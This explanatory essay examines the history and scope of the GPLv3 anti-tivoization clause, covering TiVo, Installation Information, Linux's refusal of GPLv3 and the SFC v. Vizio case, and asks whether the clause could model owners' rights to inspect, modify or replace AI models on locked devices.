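# Does the GPLv3 anti-tivoization clause offer a model for user control of AI on locked hardware?

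## What is tivoization, and what is its counterpart for AI models?

Tivoization is the practice of selling a device that contains copyleft software but will not run versions the owner has modified. A copyleft licence lets anyone copy and change a program, on condition that whoever receives their version gets the same rights. Tivoization is named after TiVo, a television recorder that ran on the free operating system Linux. In June 2007 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), an American charity, published version 3 of its copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), with a clause against the practice. Under GPLv3, a company that sells consumer devices containing GPLv3 software must supply whatever owners need to install modified versions.

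Phones and other devices now contain AI models that their owners mostly cannot change, and much larger models run on company servers, out of users' reach. Whether the GPLv3 clause could be a template for user control of these models depends partly on how similar these restrictions are to tivoization.

### Source code, copyleft and signing keys

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language. A compiler turns that text into object code, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Object code is very hard to change usefully, so in practice people need the source code to modify a program. GPLv3, a licence from the GNU Project, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as any other form.

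Copyleft gets its legal force from copyright. The preamble to GPLv3, which ManualsLib hosts as part of a device manual, describes how developers assert copyright over their program and then offer everyone a licence to copy, distribute and modify it. A manufacturer needs that licence to ship the program, and must meet its conditions, mainly that customers can get the source code and receive the same rights. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* lists the freedoms these conditions protect: to use the software for any purpose, to change it, to share it, and to share the changes.

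A customer can hold all of those rights on paper and still own a machine that runs only the maker's version. *Tivoisation explained*, a blog post from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), breaks the technique into three elements. The manufacturer installs a chip that checks software before running it. The chip can recognise approved software, and the manufacturer withholds the information an owner would need to get other software approved.

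Devices usually recognise approved software by its digital signature. The maker creates a pair of linked numbers, a secret signing key and a public key, and builds the public key into the device. For each release, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the program and uses the signing key to produce a matching signature. When the device starts, it recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone changes even one line of the program, the fingerprint changes and the old signature fails, and nobody can make a new one without the signing key.

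The check itself can protect a device's owner, and the dispute is over who decides which software is approved. FSFE points out that owners could sign all the software on their own computers, so that a program altered by a virus would not run. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, gives the example of a laptop owner who fears that someone with brief physical access will tamper with the machine.

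### The TiVo recorder

TiVo shipped its first recorders to shops on 31 March 1999 and then published the source of its modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *From Server Room to Living Room*, Barton (2003), TiVo's co-founder and chief technical officer, wrote that the recorder was "of necessity a closed system". TiVo had to prevent theft of its programme-guide service. It also sold the hardware at no profit and earned its money from the service, so customers who turned the box into something else were bad for business. Even so, Barton noted that on some versions hobbyists could build a kernel from the published source and load it, and the TiVo application would still run.

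On other versions of the TiVo, owners apparently could not run a modified kernel. In April 2003 Kelson (2003) told the Linux kernel mailing list that the firmware of the Series 2 boxes would not run an unsigned kernel. A week or so later Miller (2003), a kernel developer at the software company Red Hat, complained there that his code had helped make the product possible and yet he could not boot his own kernel on it. He also thought TiVo's conduct was probably legal. FSFLA (2007), the FSF's Latin American sister organisation, recounted the argument for its legality with evident scepticism. The argument was that GPLv2, which covers Linux, grants rights to copy, distribute and modify, and that TiVo honoured those rights. On this argument, the signature check restricted only the running of modified copies on one particular box, and GPLv2 grants no right to that.

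Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project and popularised the word "tivoization", said in a talk that a device's owner could get the source code, change it and install the result, and then "it won't run, period". Coding Horror's *Tivoization and the GPL* quotes the talk.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL, disputes this. Kühn, who led the FSF's enforcement action against TiVo from 2002, writes in *“Tivoization” & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL* (2021) that TiVo handed over the missing installation instructions when the FSF asked, and that owners could reinstall Linux. By his account, TiVo later designed the proprietary application on its 2006 Series 3 boxes to stop working once the owner had changed the operating system. The box would still start, but only as a small server with video hardware attached. Kühn and his colleague Gingerich, in *Understanding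 Installation Requirements in GPLv2* (2021), argue that GPLv2 already entitled owners to reinstall the GPL parts of a device's software, but did not entitle them to have the maker's proprietary parts keep working. Corbet reports that more developers lean towards the view that GPLv2 does not prohibit tivoization.

Kelson's message is hard to reconcile with Kühn's claim that, to his knowledge, TiVo never prevented reinstallation. Kühn adds that he has not examined TiVo's compliance since late 2003, and the boxes differed between models, so both men may be right about the machines they had in mind. On either account, the owner of a locked TiVo could not change its copy of Linux and still have a working TiVo. The disagreement also matters for AI models, because a maker could stop an altered model from starting, or let it start but switch off the features people bought the device for.

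### What an AI model consists of

Most current AI models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. The arrangement of the layers is the model's architecture. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished model is stored as an architecture and a very long list of numbers, the weights. A person can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave by reading this list. Lawyers and programmers disagree over whether it resembles source code, object code or neither.

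A model needs software to load its weights and perform the arithmetic, and usually an accelerator, a chip built for that kind of calculation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from an AI system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. A user who dislikes what an AI product does may therefore be objecting to a filter, in which case changing the weights would not help.

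Developers can also alter a model after its main training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. The original training can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, so outsiders can realistically modify a model if they have its weights. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer access only through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

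How much control a user could have depends a great deal on where the model runs, and three situations cover most of the ground.

One case is a model on a locked consumer device, such as a phone that turns speech into text without a network connection. The owner has paid for the hardware, which stores a copy of the weights, perhaps encrypted. But the maker holds the signing key and so controls what the phone will load. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Tyrants*, a running list of locked devices, has a 2023 entry on Motorola phones with a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Motorola offers a way to unlock them, but the owner must create an account and identify the phone's model. The entry is about the operating system, but the same lock would apply to a model that ships as part of the operating system.

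Another case is a model on accelerators that belong to an operator, an organisation that runs a model for other people on its own hardware. For example, a hospital might buy a rack of servers and use a vendor's model to write up consultations. The hospital owns the chips and holds a copy of the weights. The doctors who use the model and the patients whose words go into it have neither. "User control" could therefore mean the hospital's control of the model as against the vendor's, or the doctor's as against the hospital's.

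The last is a model that people reach only through an API. They send requests and receive answers over the network, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. GPLv3's duties apply to "conveying" a program, which roughly means passing on a copy. Debian's *GNU General Public License version 3* states that interaction over a network with no transfer of a copy is not conveying.

### Inspecting, modifying and replacing

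People who ask for control over an AI model can want quite different things.

Some owners want to inspect the model on their device. A parent might suspect that the model in a talking toy nudges children towards the maker's other products, and ask a researcher to find out. Others want to modify the model. If a dictation model keeps getting someone's speech wrong, they might fine-tune it on recordings of their voice. Others want to replace the model. When the maker of a smart speaker stops updating its assistant, the owner might install an open-weight model that works better in Welsh.

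These wishes call for different things from the vendor:

| What the user wants to do | Access to the vendor's weights | Ability to install a model on the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model | Needed | Not needed |
| Modify the model | Needed | Needed |
| Replace the model | Not needed | Needed |

The table simplifies a little, because the parent could learn something by talking to the toy for a weekend, without access to the weights. But a model may behave badly only on rare inputs that nobody thinks to try, and a researcher who can examine the weights directly has more evidence than one who can only ask questions. Modifying the model requires the weights, since fine-tuning starts from the existing numbers and adjusts them. Even an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the originals unchanged, has to fit the model it adapts. The device also has to accept the modified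 version before it can run there.

With a right to replace the model, the owner supplies a new one. The speaker's maker would have to let the hardware load it, and would probably have to document the accelerator and how the rest of the software sends requests to the model. The maker's own weights could stay secret, or the owner could delete them without reading them. A company that considers its weights its most valuable asset therefore has much less to lose from a right to replace than from a right to inspect or modify.

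TiVo's customers already had the source code of the GPL software, because GPLv2 required it, but many of them had a box that would not accept their changes. The GPLv3 clause addresses the restriction on the device and relies on the rest of the licence to provide the source code. The owner of a phone with a proprietary model lacks both access to the weights and a device that would accept a changed model. On its own, the clause therefore corresponds most closely to a right to replace a model, or to install an altered copy of one whose weights are already public. The closest AI equivalent of a tivoized product would be a device that ships with an open-weight model but will not run the owner's fine-tuned version.

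*An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a 2026 proposal from the French open-source consultancy inno3, also starts from the GPLv3 clause but draws a different comparison. Its counterpart to tivoization is the release of weights without the training data or scripts that produced them. That looks more like withholding source code than locking a device, because a vendor could publish every script and dataset and still sell a device that blocked altered models.

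### A licence condition and a general duty

The inno3 proposal is a note that copyright holders can attach to software under a copyleft licence, stating how they interpret the licence's existing terms when the program includes an AI model. The note applies only to people who use that software. GPLv3's anti-tivoization clause is limited in the same way, because it is a condition of permission to use other people's code. A television maker that dislikes the condition can use other software instead.

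A general rule for AI could not rely on that bargain. It would apply to deployers, the companies that put models into products or offer them as services, whether or not they had used anyone's copyleft work. A phone maker that trained its own model and wrote its own software needs no outsider's permission to ship them, so it has no licence conditions to meet. The question is whether it should still have to let users inspect, modify or replace its models, under a rule based on a clause that binds only those who chose to ship GPLv3 code.

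## What does GPLv3 require of companies that sell locked devices?

The anti-tivoization clause takes up a few paragraphs in section 6 of GPLv3, the section on passing on a program as object code. Anyone who does this must also supply the Corresponding Source, which is GPLv3's term for the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify the program. For some devices, the clause adds the duty to supply what owners need to install modified versions, which GPLv3 calls Installation Information. In the copy of the licence in the GNU C++ Library manual, a company has this duty when four things are true:

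1. The company conveys object code covered by GPLv3.
2. It conveys the code in a User Product, with one, or specifically for use in one. A User Product is roughly a consumer device or a fitting for a home.
3. It does so as part of a transaction that gives the customer possession and use of the device, either permanently or for a fixed term.
4. The company or someone else can still install modified object code on the device.

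If a company conveys the code but any of the other conditions is not met, it must still provide the source code to its customers, but it may keep the device locked. A company that runs the program only on its own servers does not convey it, so it does not have to provide users with the source code or the information needed to install modified versions.

Whoever supplies the device must provide the Installation Information. A volunteer who publishes replacement software for someone else's television conveys object code for use in a User Product, but she doesn't have to provide Installation Information because she isn't supplying the television.

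### Which products count

In the drafts of January and July 2006, the duty to hand over keys applied to every kind of device. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) narrowed it to User Products in the third draft, in March 2007, and its *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains why. Some companies and governments with specialised or large computer systems had said they preferred not to control those systems themselves. The FSF still thought such locks were wrong on any device. But most, if not all, of the locked devices that ran GPL software were consumer electronics, and individual buyers had too little market power to make manufacturers remove the locks.

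This reasoning only partly fits AI on an operator's hardware. A hospital that buys servers to run a vendor's model can negotiate over who controls it, and may well want the vendor to control it. But the doctors and patients who depend on the model have no part in that negotiation, and the FSF's argument does not cover them.

A User Product is either a consumer product or "anything designed or sold for incorporation into a dwelling". A consumer product is tangible personal property "normally used for personal, family, or household purposes", a definition the FSF copied from the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, an American consumer protection law. American courts and regulators had interpreted those words for three decades, generally in consumers' favour, and the FSF hoped this record would give manufacturers some legal certainty.

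The Act classifies a product by its type, regardless of who buys it. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Rules, Regulations, Statements and Interpretations under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act* (2022), treats a product as a consumer product if personal use of that type of product is "not uncommon", whatever share of sales is for personal use. It gives cars and typewriters as examples. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) also cites Tandy Corp. v. Marymac Industries, a 1981 Texas case which held that an early microcomputer, the TRS-80, was a consumer product. Its designers and advertisers had aimed it at a variety of users, including small businesses and schools, and had only recently begun to promote it for the home. The FSF concluded that even a small amount of normal personal use makes a whole product line count as a consumer product.

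Products that people rarely use at home fall outside the Act. The guidance gives farm machinery as an example. In a case that began in 2001, Judge Mills dismissed a claim about commercial sprinkler systems because they are not made for the average consumer.

Under this approach, a law firm that buys an ordinary television for its lobby has the same right to Installation Information as a family. The FSF thought that a free software licence should not discriminate against organisations. A graphics card that both gamers and AI companies buy would probably count as a consumer product, even for a company that bought a thousand of them, but an accelerator that only data centres use would not.

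Many readers, especially outside the United States, objected to a reference to an American statute in an international licence. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that the FSF replaced the reference with three principles for deciding what counts as a consumer product. Doubtful cases count as consumer products. A product is judged by the typical use of its class, regardless of how a particular buyer uses it. Commercial use does not exempt a product unless it is the only significant use. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the clause by labelling an ordinary consumer device "for professionals".

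The FSF added the words about dwellings because it thought Magnuson-Moss covered too little of what goes into a home. Under the official guidance, wiring is a consumer product when someone buys it over the counter, but not when it is already part of a house they buy. Separate equipment, such as a furnace or an air conditioner, counts either way. A lighting controller that a builder had wired into the walls might be hard to classify under Magnuson-Moss, but it is clearly a User Product under GPLv3.

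A month after the licence came out, a specialist in commercial software licensing argued in SlashData's *GPLv3* (2007) that its definition of a User Product could cover anything in a home, including furniture, alarm systems and devices not yet invented, so nobody could estimate the consequences. Stevenson, a technology lawyer, also finds the definition somewhat vague in *Complying with GPL v3's User Product Clause* (2022). He reports that people generally read it to include televisions, home routers, smart appliances and even cars.

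The wording is broad, but it affects only manufacturers that choose GPLv3 software and also lock their devices. The *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance* (Moglen and Choudhary, 2014) calls the requirement "trivial" where there is no lock. (Moglen wrote GPLv3 with Stallman.) The breadth would matter more in a law that applied to every maker of household AI products.

The definition of "User Product" has no exception for dangerous products. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) considered adding implantable medical devices to the definition but decided against it, reasoning that there might be legitimate health and safety rules about "inexpert and reckless modifications". In any case, it thought, someone would probably have to persuade medical regulators to allow user-modifiable implants, and it planned a campaign on the issue. The final licence does not mention implants, so they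 fall outside the definition only if they are not consumer products. The same worry about careless changes applies to some wearable devices, such as insulin pumps, and GPLv3 has no special rule for those either.

### Possession, and the power to change the code

Some readers of the early drafts worried that a company offering a public internet kiosk would have to hand out its keys. The Free Software Foundation thought that using a kiosk did not involve conveying, but it removed the doubt by limiting the duty to transactions that transfer possession and use of the device. Outright sales, long leases and purchases by instalments all qualify, whatever the contract calls them. Moglen and Choudhary also include lending or rental for a fixed term. A company therefore cannot avoid the clause just by keeping legal ownership of the device. A rolling monthly rental is harder to classify because it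 is neither permanent nor clearly for a fixed term, although a court might treat each month as a separate fixed term.

The clause also exempts a device if neither the maker nor anyone else can still install modified code on it. The licence's example is a program in ROM, memory that nobody is meant to rewrite after manufacture. The FSF had no objection to software that no party could change in practice. It found it "ethically objectionable" to refuse customers the real right to modify software while the manufacturer or some other party kept that right.

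The exemption rests on the principle that a maker may not keep the power to modify the software while denying it to the owner. The FSF's notes on the second draft, which Kuhn (2014) merged into a tutorial on the GPL, had a similar principle, that a person who receives a GPL program must get "the whole of the power to use and modify the work" that earlier licensors had. This makes the owner and the maker equal, but it does not give the owner a right to a device they can change, because the maker can achieve equality by giving up its own access.

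GPLv3 does not require a company to provide installation information for a device if no one, including the company, can install modified software on it. By 2007 many phone makers no longer wanted to give up that ability. SlashData's article points out that most of the big ones already used over-the-air updates to rewrite the ROM image on phones they had sold, and that a forthcoming standard would let them replace individual components. A maker that can do this seems to lose the exemption. According to the article, the drafters probably did not intend this, but it follows from the FSF's principle that if a maker keeps the power to change a device's software, the owner should have it too.

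Whether an AI product is exempt would depend largely on how its maker maintains it. A toy with a model fixed in silicon would be exempt, but a phone whose maker sends out a new speech model every few months would not.

One drawback is that a maker can qualify for the exemption by giving up its own ability to change the GPLv3 code once the device leaves its hands, which means it can't send security fixes for that code. *GPLv3 & LGPLv3*, conference slides on how to comply by Smith and Wilson (2011) of the chipmaker Intel, lists this as an option, along with running the code on a remote server without giving users a copy, or staying out of consumer products.

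### A television and a server

Suppose a company makes a television that contains a GPLv3 program. The television checks signatures when it starts, and the company updates it over the internet. The company sells some sets outright and leases others for two years. It also sells a locked rack server with the same program, but only to businesses.

| Condition | Television sold outright | Television leased for two years | Server sold only to businesses |
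|---|---|---|---|
| The company conveys object code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The device is a User Product | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer gets possession and use | Yes, permanently | Yes, for a fixed term | Yes, permanently |
| Someone can still install modified code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company owes Installation Information | Yes | Yes | No |

The household that leases its television has the same right as the one that bought it. The server's buyers get the source code and can run a modified version of the program on another machine, but the company doesn't have to help them run it on the server. The hospital with its rack of AI servers would be in the same position as the server's buyers.

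The server falls outside the clause because people do not normally use that kind of machine at home. Selling it only to businesses would not be enough to exempt it. If households commonly used similar servers to store films, the server would probably be a User Product, and the company would owe its business customers Installation Information too. If the company put the television's program in ROM and nobody could update it, the company would owe the television's owners only the source code, not Installation Information.

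### What Installation Information has to achieve

GPLv3 defines Installation Information as "any methods, procedures, authorization keys, or other information" needed to install and run a modified version on the device. The information must be enough to ensure that the functioning of the modified program is "in no case prevented or interfered with solely because modification has been made". A maker still meets this standard if a bug in the owner's change crashes the program, but not if the device disables some functions solely because it detects a change. The information must also be in a publicly documented format, with no special password or key needed to read it. GPLv2 has no equivalent standard, and DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) reports that a California court declined to read one into it.

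The Free Software Foundation reached this wording after several attempts. The first draft treated keys as part of the source code because, according to the *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006), the rest of the code would not always be enough to leave owners in control of their machines.

The second draft kept this approach but reworded the standard and added two examples. *Second revision of GPLv3 draft* (Szmidt, 2006) compares the two texts. The first draft required keys that made a modified version function identically to the original in all circumstances, except where the owner had changed it. The second required keys that let a modified version do everything the original could do, in the same range of circumstances. If the original could play certain DVDs, a modified version had to be able to play them too. If the original communicated with an online service, the service had to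 be unable to tell the two versions apart. According to the notes that Kuhn preserved, a key stored inside the device was not enough unless the owner could read and copy it. Signature checks were acceptable as long as the owner decided whether to run a modified version.

Critics objected to equating cryptographic keys with source code. Some found the provision too complicated, and others worried that it would catch legitimate uses of encryption. Smith and Wilson quote Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and saw no sane way to separate good uses of signing from bad ones. In the third draft, the Free Software Foundation (FSF) dropped the examples and moved the duty to section 6, where it became a condition of conveying object code. The FSF argued that a lock can take away the freedom to change a program just as withholding the source code can. It also conceded that the earlier versions had been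 needlessly complex.

The move to section 6 is relevant to AI because a rule about installation can require a maker to open a lock without anyone first deciding whether a key is source code. An equivalent rule for AI would likewise avoid the question of whether weights are source code.

A maker can comply without giving away its own signing key. The GNU Project notes that, depending on the device's design, it may be enough to provide instructions or explain how to bypass a hardware integrity check. Stevenson suggests issuing a second key, which would let owners install their own code without marking it as the maker's. Another option is a development mode in which the device accepts unsigned code. Kuhn and Webster (2017), in *Safely Copylefted Cars*, compare this to Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, whose owners could unlock the bootloader, but doing so erased their personal data. The device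 can display a warning that it is no longer in its original state.

The standard protects only the GPLv3 program and modified versions of it, so the maker's other software is allowed to stop working when an owner installs a modified version. Kuhn and Webster therefore argue that TiVo's method would probably have complied with GPLv3 if Linux had been under that licence. By their account, owners could install a modified kernel, but TiVo's proprietary application would then not run. Kuhn checked this reading with Stallman, who agreed. If the firmware instead rejected unsigned kernels, as Kelson reported of the Series 2, TiVo's method would have violated GPLv3. Whether the clause prohibits the practice tivoization is named after therefore depends on which account is correct.

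Kuhn and Webster give the example of a smart thermostat that permanentlyloses the company's proprietary application when the owner unlocks it. The owner still has a small computer that runs the original product's GPL software, plus any modifications, but it probably no longer controls the temperature. In their car example, the GPLv3 code is in the entertainment system, and the car can be set to lock its parking brake and not start if the owner unlocks that system. They doubt that anyone intended this result, and explain that the drafters of GPLv3 had expected much more device software to be under the licence. Stevenson also thinks that permanent deletion complies with GPLv3, though it would probably irritate the people who enforce the GPL, and he warns that no court has tested any of these methods.

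*A Comprehensive Consideration of Installation Requirements of the GPL* (Kuhn and Webster, 2018) tries to persuade companies that they can meet the requirements. But the easier it is to comply, the less the owner may receive. A smart speaker could use GPLv3 software to load a proprietary model that understands speech. The maker could let the owner modify the loading software but delete the model as soon as she did. An owner who wanted the speaker to understand Welsh could then install an open-weight model, if she could also replace anything else that had been removed. But an owner who only wanted to fix a fault in the loading software would lose the assistant she had bought. A rule for AI would need to specify which parts of a product must keep working after the owner changes the software.

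### Support, warranty and network access

GPLv3 does not require the maker to continue support, warranty or updates for a program that the owner has modified, and the final draft extended this exemption to the device itself. Other law may still protect the owner. Under US guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company cannot refuse to honor a written warranty because the customer used an "unauthorized" part or service, if the defect is unrelated to that part or service. If that principle also applies to software, a company could not refuse to repair a television's faulty screen merely because the owner had changed the operating system.

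GPLv3 gives network access more protection. A company may deny access to a modified device when the modification itself "materially and adversely affects the operation of the network", or when it breaks the network's rules and communication protocols. The Free Software Foundation kept the wording about rules general so that reasonable enforcement policies could develop. Kuhn and Webster read the clause to mean that a maker would violate GPLv3 by disabling the wifi hardware of a modified thermostat that was causing no disruption.

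The requirements are less clear when a device depends on the maker's online service. A modified voice assistant might handle simple requests itself and send harder ones to a model on the company's servers. If the company stopped answering, the owner could call that a denial of network access, while the company could call it an end to a support service. The second draft would have favoured the owner because it required that the service be unable to detect the modification, but the final text does not have that rule. Kuhn and Webster expect the question to come up rarely for a thermostat, because the company's application would already be gone and nothing on the device could log in to the service. The owner's realistic option, they write, would be to build a replacement for the server as well.

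## What happened after GPLv3 adopted the clause?

The anti-tivoization clause applies to a device only if the maker ships GPLv3 software on it, so its effect depended on which programs switched to the new licence. The Linux kernel, which runs on televisions, routers, phones and TiVo's own recorders, stayed under GPLv2.

### Why Linux stayed on GPLv2

In January 2006, days after the FSF published its first draft of GPLv3, Linus Torvalds told the kernel mailing list that he would not convert Linux to the new license and that he thought it insane to demand people's private signing keys. He saw GPLv2 as an exchange in which companies may use the code and must publish their changes to it. In his view, companies may do what they like with their own hardware, and a customer who dislikes a locked box can buy a different one. He has not changed his mind. Corbet reports that Torvalds celebrated a court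 ruling on the point in December 2025, and describes his policy as freedom that extends only to the software.

In September 2006 ten prominent kernel developers responded to the second draft with a joint statement, *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3*. They said they disliked media companies using locks to control people's machines, but they would not accept a licence that restricted what others could build with the code. They also feared that a company could endanger its whole patent portfolio just by putting a GPLv3 program on its website. They expected free software to split, since nobody may combine GPLv2-only code with code under GPLv3.

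The FSF replied within days that the draft did not restrict use. A company could run the program for any purpose and make it do anything, but the company could not give the program to other people while keeping control over what they did with it.

Much of this dispute is about who the user is. The kernel developers thought a company that builds a locked recorder is using Linux and that the draft forbade that use, while the FSF thought the user is the person who takes the recorder home. The FSF was right about the wording, because the duty applies only to a company that passes on a copy. But the developers were right that the draft would rule out a kind of product that GPLv2, on the more common reading, had allowed.

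Torvalds said he was fairly pleased with the narrower third draft, but he still considered GPLv2 the better licence. Switching the kernel to GPLv3 would also have been difficult. Many projects license their code under a given version of the GPL "or any later version", but the kernel's licence notice specifies version 2. Thousands of people hold copyright in parts of Linux, and changing the licence would have meant getting nearly all of them to agree or replacing the code of those who didn't. So the kernel might well have stayed on GPLv2 even if its developers had liked the clause.

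Corbet thinks that if Linux had moved to GPLv3, much of the industry built around it might have gone elsewhere and taken its funding for kernel development with it. He acknowledges that some developers would gladly have accepted that for more freedom. One commenter on his article takes a position between Torvalds's and the FSF's. The commenter strongly supports owners' right to do what they like with what they buy, but wants to keep that question separate from software licensing, partly because Linux also runs military and safety equipment that other rules require to be locked.

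### Which manufacturers avoided GPLv3

In its 2007 annual report to American regulators, TiVo warned investors that it might be unable to use future improvements to Linux if the proposed GPLv3 became widespread. The problem did not arise because the kernel stayed on GPLv2.

Other manufacturers had to decide how to handle the smaller programs around the kernel, many of which come from the GNU Project and moved to GPLv3. The Yocto Project, whose tools manufacturers use to assemble a version of Linux for a particular device, documents a setting that excludes all GPLv3 packages. For some years it also offered a collection of outdated programs, each in its last GPLv2 version. Manufacturers that used these versions had to do without the authors' later security fixes, which suggests that some companies were willing to accept considerable security risk to avoid GPLv3.

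Carmakers were among those wary of GPLv3. The GENIVI Alliance, a consortium of carmakers and suppliers that developed shared dashboard software, kept GPLv3 code out of its platform. The industry's main concern was that an owner with Installation Information might make the car unsafe and the maker would be blamed. Kuhn and Webster wrote *Safely Copylefted Cars* to answer that concern.

Apple is the example people cite most often. It kept a pre-GPLv3 version of Bash, a command-line program, and in 2019 made zsh the default on new Macs instead. In 2011 it replaced Samba, a network file-sharing program that had moved to GPLv3, with its own software. It also replaced the GNU compiler with Clang. However, Apple did not publicly give the licence as its reason for these changes, and the compiler is a poor example. Apple had been funding the project behind Clang since 2005, and had technical reasons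 to want a compiler it could build into its other tools.

It is also hard to tell whether Apple avoided GPLv3 because of the anti-tivoization clause or because of the license's patent terms. A company that contributes code to a GPLv3 program must license the patents its version needs to everyone who receives it, and a company that passes on the program may not sue people for patent infringement merely for using it. These terms apply whether or not a device is locked. In 2007 the owner of a Mac could replace Bash without Apple's help, so the anti-tivoization clause would have had almost no effect on Apple there, and the patent terms look like the better explanation. But the first iPhone, which was locked, went on sale the day the FSF published GPLv3, and the clause gave a company that shared code between Macs and iPhones a reason to keep GPLv3 programs off both.

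Red Hat and Oracle, which sell Linux for servers, distribute current versions of Bash and many other GPLv3 programs to business customers, so the patent terms have not put off every large company. Their customers can generally install what they like. The clause would change most for makers of locked consumer devices, and the Yocto setting exists largely for such products. This suggests that the clause is a substantial reason consumer electronics companies avoid GPLv3, though it is far from proof.

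Some manufacturers objected to modification by customers long before GPLv3. The Lesser GPL, or LGPL, is a milder copyleft licence for libraries, which are code that many programs share. It requires companies to let customers modify the library. Google's Android documentation says that most device makers do not want to be bound by that requirement, and gives this as one reason Android prefers other licences for most software above the kernel. These companies would probably have resisted the anti-tivoization clause however the FSF had worded it.

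The number of GPLv3 projects is weak evidence of the clause's effect, because a program can adopt the licence without ever being installed on a locked device. For example, the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) reports that GNU Automake moved to GPLv3 with version 1.20. Automake helps programmers prepare software for compilation and normally stays on their computers, so the move doesn't give the owner of a television any new control over it.

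### A buyer sues Vizio

The most important American case about these rights concerns GPLv2. In October 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio, now owned by Walmart, in a California state court. Vizio's SmartCast televisions run Linux and more than a dozen other copyleft packages. The Conservancy had bought one and wanted to develop a version of the television's software that did not track viewers for advertising. According to Corbet's description of the complaint, Vizio makes far more money from advertising and viewers' data than from selling televisions. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the source code.

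Programmers had usually brought American GPL cases, as copyright owners. The Conservancy sued as a customer, for breach of contract. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that anyone who buys a television is a third-party beneficiary, someone the contract is meant to benefit and who can therefore enforce it. In December 2023 the court let this claim go forward. As DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) explains, the judge held that federal copyright law did not displace it. She has not yet decided whether buyers are beneficiaries.

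The Conservancy later added a simpler argument. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the argument is that a menu on the television offers the source code on request, and a Conservancy employee accepted that offer through Vizio's customer support. If that argument holds, Vizio made a direct promise to a customer, and the claim doesn't depend on what the programmers intended. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was entirely changing its theory of the case with trial fast approaching.

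On 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy. FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) reported it while the final outcome was still pending. The tentative ruling did not stand; according to Baker Botts, the court found that the two sides disagreed about who had made the request and when, and left those questions for trial.

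Vizio had meanwhile asked for its own ruling. On 23 December, in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Leal ruled that GPLv2 and LGPLv2.1 did not require Vizio to provide what people would need to install modified software on the same televisions "while ensuring the TVs continue to function properly".

The Conservancy relied on GPLv2's definition of source code, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation of the executable". Leal held that, in context, this requires Vizio to supply the code in a form that people can obtain and revise for use in other applications, but not to ensure that a television keeps all its features or works properly after they reinstall the code. She found the licences unambiguous and saw no basis for implying such a duty, since the drafters could easily have included it.

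Vizio also argued that GPLv3's express duty about reinstallation suggests that GPLv2 contains no such duty. Leal did not need to adopt this argument. If other courts accept it, the FSF will have inadvertently made the right to reinstall harder to claim under GPLv2 by spelling it out in GPLv3. GPLv2 covers far more of the software in locked devices.

The Conservancy replied the next day, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never claimed this. It wrote that no version of the GPL, not even GPLv3, requires "that the device continues to function properly" after the owner changes the software. It compared this to installing Linux on a Windows laptop, where the owner does not expect Microsoft Word to keep working.

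The reply is partly fair, but "irrelevant" is too strong because the ruling covers something the Conservancy did ask for. In a written answer to Vizio earlier in the case, the Conservancy had requested files that would let a skilled person install the program on the same device "such that all features of the original program are retained". "The original program" could mean just the copyleft software, without Vizio's television application. Even on that reading, Leal's order rejects a duty to preserve those features, as well as a duty to keep the television working.

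The order leaves open whether GPLv2 entitles an owner to install a modified system that starts but has lost some functions. The Conservancy says it will argue at trial that Vizio owes customers the installation scripts. Corbet doubts that it would win, and Leal's remark about "other applications" supports that doubt. Corbet also points out that owners cannot get the benefits the complaint describes, such as removing surveillance and maintaining abandoned TV models, from source code they cannot install.

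The trial has been delayed repeatedly. It was due to begin on 12 January 2026, but *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) explains that another jury trial overran. The court then moved it to 10 August. The Conservancy's case page still gave that date in June, according to *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026), but by 8 September the Conservancy had changed it to "late 2026". The page still listed the case as ongoing on 4 December, and there are no reports of an August trial or a verdict.

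The outcome could matter for the anti-tivoization clause even though Vizio's software is under older licences. If buyers can enforce GPLv2 as a contract, they could probably use the same argument to demand Installation Information under GPLv3. If they cannot, the owner of a locked device must rely on one of the programmers being willing to sue. Washington expects carmakers to watch the case because their dashboards also run open-source software.

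### German routers and the enforcement of GPLv3

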